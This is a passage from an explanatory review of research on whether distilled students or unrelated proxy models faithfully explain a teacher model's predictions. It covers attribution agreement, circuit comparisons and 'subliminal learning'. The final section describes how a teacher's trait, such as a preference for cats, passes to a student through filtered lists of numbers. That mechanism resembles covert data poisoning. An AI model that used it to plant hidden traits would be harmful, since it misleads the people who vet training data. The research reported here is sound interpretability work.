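$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} + \lambda\,\bigl[1 - \cos\bigl(E(f,x),\,E(g,x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here *E* is a heat map showing which parts of the image count towards the class the teacher chose. The added term is zero when the two models' heat maps have the same pattern. For standard networks, the heat maps came from GradCAM, which uses a network's gradients and internal activations.

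The table gives the percentage of photographs on which student and teacher agreed, first for ordinary distillation and then with the added term.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 700 passes through the data | 95.5 → 97.6 | 61.8 → 69.1 |
| With blended pairs of photographs | 96.7 → 98.2 | 62.6 → 74.6 |
| Five times as long | 97.5 → 98.8 | 69.2 → 80.2 |

The added term helped in every case and with four other student architectures. But even the best student disagreed with its teacher on a fifth of the swapped photographs.

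In a second experiment, ordinary distillation passed on little of the difference between two teachers' heat maps. Both teachers learned to recognise objects in photographs, but their training shaped their heat maps differently. One had 75.7% of its heat map inside the box that people had drawn around the object, and the other had 65.0%. Their ordinary students had 60.1% and 58.9%. A model trained without a teacher had 50.0%, so both students had gained something, but by nearly the same amount. With the added term, the students' figures were 71.1% and 60.3%. This is weaker evidence for the remedy than the bird experiment, because the training directly rewarded similar heat maps.

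The remedy requires computing the teacher's explanations, which the student was supposed to make unnecessary. GradCAM also needs access to the teacher's internals. For a closed model, an engineer would have to compute attributions from masked inputs instead. If each explanation takes 1,000 queries at 0.2 cents a query, explaining 1,000 training inputs would cost about 2,000 dollars.

That could still be worthwhile if the student then explains many thousands of inputs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also reduced the computation by producing each heat map once and cropping or flipping it together with the image. With 50 images per class, this raised agreement from 35.7% to 41.7% in a test where the teacher's outputs were also computed only once. The benefit depends on the amount of data, though. In another test, the added term raised agreement from 55.5% to 61.7% with 50 images per class, but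 only from 81.2% to 81.6% with the full training set.

### Eleven models that never imitated one another

*Surrogate Fidelity* compares language models as proxies for one another, though none was trained to imitate another. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta chose four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage.

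They recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of its probability for "true" minus the logarithm of its probability for "false". This measure works even when an interface shows only a few likely tokens. A language model turns its input into a vector *z* and has a fixed vector *u* for every token. The log-probability of a token is *z* · *u* minus a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary. The constant is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

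$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}})$$

Chlenski and colleagues then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. These changes are called leave-one-out attributions. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they calculated two squared correlations (*r*²), one between the models' log-odds and one between their attributions. An *r*² is 1 if a straight line converts one model's numbers exactly into the other's, and 0 if the numbers have no linear relationship.

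The median *r*² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for sentence attributions. When single words were removed instead of sentences, the median for attributions was only 0.168. The table includes other tasks and the models' attention, discussed below.

| Task | Predictions | Attributions | Attention | One model's attention against another's attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
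| BoolQ, words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| Logical inference (ANLI, round 1) | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.949 | 0.016 |
| Reading exams (RACE) | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

The last two tasks have more than two possible answers and use a generalisation of *r*², so their figures are comparable only within a row. Models agreed more on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. Even the most similar pair, two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, had an *r*² of 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions.

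Models can also agree on attributions without responding to what the sentences say. For example, removing the question moves almost any model away from its answer. To measure how much agreement arises this way, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among pieces of text with the same role and position, taken from prompts that matched in correct answer and in each model's answer. The median *r*² between the models was still 0.175 after shuffling. For sentences in the passage alone, *r*² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models agree to some extent about the content.

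Random variation explains almost none of the remaining disagreement. Closed models give slightly different outputs each time, but the correlation between runs was 0.953 for GPT-4o's attributions and 0.958 for GPT-4.1's. The product of these correlations, 0.913, is the highest *r*² one could expect between the two models, and the limit is higher for every other pair.

### Agreement on answers or on confidence

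The 0.718 for predictions is less impressive than it looks. Suppose two models both have log-odds of about 5 when the answer is "true" and about −5 when it is "false", each varying independently by about 2.2 in either direction. They nearly always give the same answer, and the *r*² over all questions is about 0.7. But among the questions whose answer is "true", the two models' confidence levels are unrelated.

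The real models behaved somewhat like this. Among questions with the answer "true" that both models got right, the median *r*² was 0.214 for predictions and 0.559 for attributions. For "false", the figures were 0.197 and 0.508. This reverses the overall result, which means that the 0.718 mostly measures agreement about which answer is right, and much less about how sure to be. It doesn't mean that the models agree more on reasons than on answers, because they both answered all of these questions correctly.

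Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a proxy. Across the 55 pairs, the rankings by prediction agreement and by attribution agreement had a correlation of 0.94. An engineer can therefore use predictions to pick the best candidate, then compare attributions on a sample to check whether it is good enough.

### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

Some questions are much better suited to a proxy than others. Chlenski and colleagues studied this with Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open proxy for GPT-4o in their set. For each question, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. This measure, which they call support, is the largest drop in Qwen's log-odds for its own answer when one sentence is removed.

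On the third of questions with the highest support, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Picking a sentence at random on the high-support questions would give a match 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would give one 63% of the time. Results were similar for the other five models that the researchers queried through an interface, which Qwen matched on 76% to 86% of high-support questions and 43% to 53% of the others. Those models matched one another on 78% of the high-support questions, so Qwen matched them about as often as another large model would.

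Support requires no calls to GPT-4o, so an engineer can use it to decide which explanations to trust before paying for anything. Qwen's confidence is no substitute, because its top sentence did not match more often on the questions where it was most confident, for any of the six models. A model can be highly confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

The method works mainly when the answer is "true", because one sentence in the passage often states it. A "false" answer may depend on something the passage leaves out, and removing sentences can't show that. The method also fails to explain most mistakes. When one of the six models answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the two models' top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even at high support. When Qwen made the same mistake, they matched 66% to 80% of the time. The same-answer check would catch cases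 where only Qwen was right.

### Why attention agrees and attributions don't

Attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each earlier token, were very similar across the five open models that Chlenski and colleagues examined, with a median *r*² of 0.904. But one model's attention weights were almost no help in predicting another model's attributions.

One reason is that attention is never negative. A sentence that supports "true" and one that supports "false" can receive equal attention, but their attributions have opposite signs. Ignoring the signs raises the *r*² to 0.199. Part of that comes from the question, which gets a lot of attention and has a large effect in every model. For passage sentences of similar length, the *r*² is only 0.114.

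The other reason is that attention shows where a model takes information from, while an attribution depends on what the information does to the answer. If removing a sentence changes the final vector by Δ*z*, and *v* is the difference between the vectors for "true" and "false", then

$$\Delta\ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert\,\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

A change to the vector, however large, has no effect on the answer if it is at right angles to *v*. The open models agreed well on the size of the change (*r*² = 0.843) but poorly on its alignment with *v* (*r*² = 0.201). The agreement on size came mostly from the role of the text, since removing instructions changes the vector a lot in every model. For passage sentences alone, the *r*² for size was 0.599.

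Similar attention maps are very weak evidence that two models use a text in the same way. The size of the change in a proxy's final vector is a better internal signal. Among passage sentences of similar length, it explained about 40% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, but it can't show which answer a sentence favours.

### How screened proxies reach 90%

The screened proxies of Liu and colleagues gave explanations with over 90% of the fidelity of the teacher's own. That result and the *r*² of 0.451 can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies measure different things.

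The most important difference is that Liu and colleagues test whether a linear explanation predicts the teacher's answers on masked copies, rather than comparing scores. Explanations with very different scores can predict those answers equally well. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever at least two of three sentences remain. A linear explanation that predicts "true" when the remaining sentences' scores total more than 4.5 will match every answer, whether the scores are 4, 3 and 2 or 2, 3 and 4. Both sets of scores give a fidelity of 100%, but they rank the sentences in opposite orders.

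The 90% also includes whatever a constant answer would achieve, which adds nothing to an *r*². The methods remove text differently, too. LIME and Kernel SHAP combine results from 1,000 masked copies, many with several parts missing, while leave-one-out tests each part in a single context. Combining many contexts probably smooths out some of the differences between models.

Finally, Liu and colleagues report fidelity only for proxies that passed a test, and only on inputs where both models gave the same answer. Chlenski and colleagues include every pair and every question. Across their pairs of one open and one closed model, the median *r*² for attributions was 0.404 over all questions and 0.531 over those that both models answered correctly. The best such pair reached 0.555 over all questions. Filtering therefore explains part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from comparing answers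 instead of scores.

A screened proxy can be good enough to predict when an edit will change the teacher's answer, or to find an example that misleads the teacher. But reporting that one sentence mattered more than another requires comparing the scores directly.

### What distillation does to a model's circuits

Attributions only concern inputs and outputs. Some researchers want to study the student's internals to learn how the teacher computes its answers. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the internals of several teachers and students, mainly GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and its student DistilGPT2, with 6 layers and 82 million.

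The models had to continue a series of numbers mixed with other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams looked for each model's circuit, the set of internal parts that does the task. They replaced the activity of one part at a time with an average from scrambled inputs, and kept the parts whose replacement reduced the model's preference for the right number by at least 20%. The table shows this reduction for the most important attention heads.

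| What the head does | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carries numbers to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Helps find the next number | 35% | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | 28% | No such head |

The student had counterparts for three of the four heads, but it relied on each about twice as much as the teacher did, or more. It seems to have lost the teacher's backups. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model with half as many layers has fewer parts to share the work.

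Other parts merged or disappeared. One processing layer in the student resembled two in the teacher, and both models used these layers to compute the next number. The teacher also had a layer that pushed it slightly towards wrongly repeating the last number. The student had nothing similar, so studying the student would not reveal this flaw in the teacher.

Haskins and Adams found the same general pattern in BERT and its student DistilBERT as in Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-billion-parameter student. On average, removing a part hurt the student's performance 2.6 to 4 times as much as the teacher's. They expect this pattern, but not the attention heads' particular roles, to hold more widely.

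They also propose a score for how closely two models' internals match:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\bigl(1 - |a_i - b_i|\bigr)$$

The sum runs over the teacher's *n* parts, each paired with the student part most similar to it. For each pair, *s* is the similarity of their activity, and *a* and *b* are the importance of the teacher's part and the student's part, each relative to the most important part in its own model. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task, and the Llama pair scored 0.98. The Llama student began as a copy of its teacher with some layers removed, so a close match is not surprising.

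These scores can overstate how similar two models' reasons are. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student and have different architectures, still scored 0.77. GPT-2 can work out from a sentence about John and Mary that John gave the milk to Mary, and DistilGPT2 can't, yet the two scored 0.92 on this task. The formula gives unimportant parts as much weight as important ones, so two models can score highly even if they differ in the few parts that matter.

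A circuit found in a student is therefore a reasonable guess about the teacher, but the student may exaggerate how much each part matters and may lack some parts. Testing the guess requires access to the teacher's internals, and anyone with that access could study the teacher directly. *Circuit Distillation* (2025), which trains students to match chosen circuits in the teacher, has the same problem. It may make students' internals more like their teachers', but only when the teacher is already open and researchers have already found the circuits.

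### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students that start from their teacher's weights may resemble it more closely. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Experimenters tell a language model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any response containing anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

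Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why this can happen when both models start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change *d*. Its output on an input *x* then changes by about *J*(*x*)*d*, where *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its own weights change by

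$$\eta\,J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,d$$

where η is the size of the step. The inner product of this change with *d* is η‖*J*(*x*)*d*‖², which is never negative. Training on any input at all, including a list of numbers, therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves that direction unaffected. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the argument fails.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect can occur without the same starting weights, although it is usually much weaker. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the same starting weights are required. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many small Pythia models on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. As controls, they trained others on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how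 many students were more likely than every control to choose the animal, and the typical rise in those students' preference, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

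The preference also passed between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, a different model family, but again weakly. In Pythia, much of the information was in how often each number occurred. Artificial lists with the right frequencies and no other pattern produced 40% to 92% of the effect.

Students that shared a model with their teacher had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, even when the text mentions no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of the training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the effect fell sharply. It almost vanished when a smaller Pythia model taught a larger one, the only direction they report for Pythia models of different sizes.

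Even students with the same starting weights don't always show the trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with LoRA, using its standard opening instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen. The share of answers that named the wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When they instead told the student that it was ChatGPT, the share never exceeded 20%. The effect also depended on the number of weights that LoRA added, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect in a small Pythia model after training all its weights.

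A student can pick up something about its teacher that isn't visible in the student's training data, which is encouraging for explanation. Some evidence suggests that the similarity extends to the models' internals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a finding by Blank and colleagues that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction.

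But the trait can have a different cause in each model. The teacher preferred cats because an instruction told it to. In the student, Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to changed weights acting on the word "Qwen" in the opening instruction. Someone who examined only the student would find the preference for cats but wrongly conclude that the teacher's preference depended on the name "Qwen".

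An engineer usually can't start a student from a closed teacher's weights. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 this way. A student made like this probably matches its teacher's internals more closely than any other available student, but the provider doesn't let anyone inspect the student's internals either.
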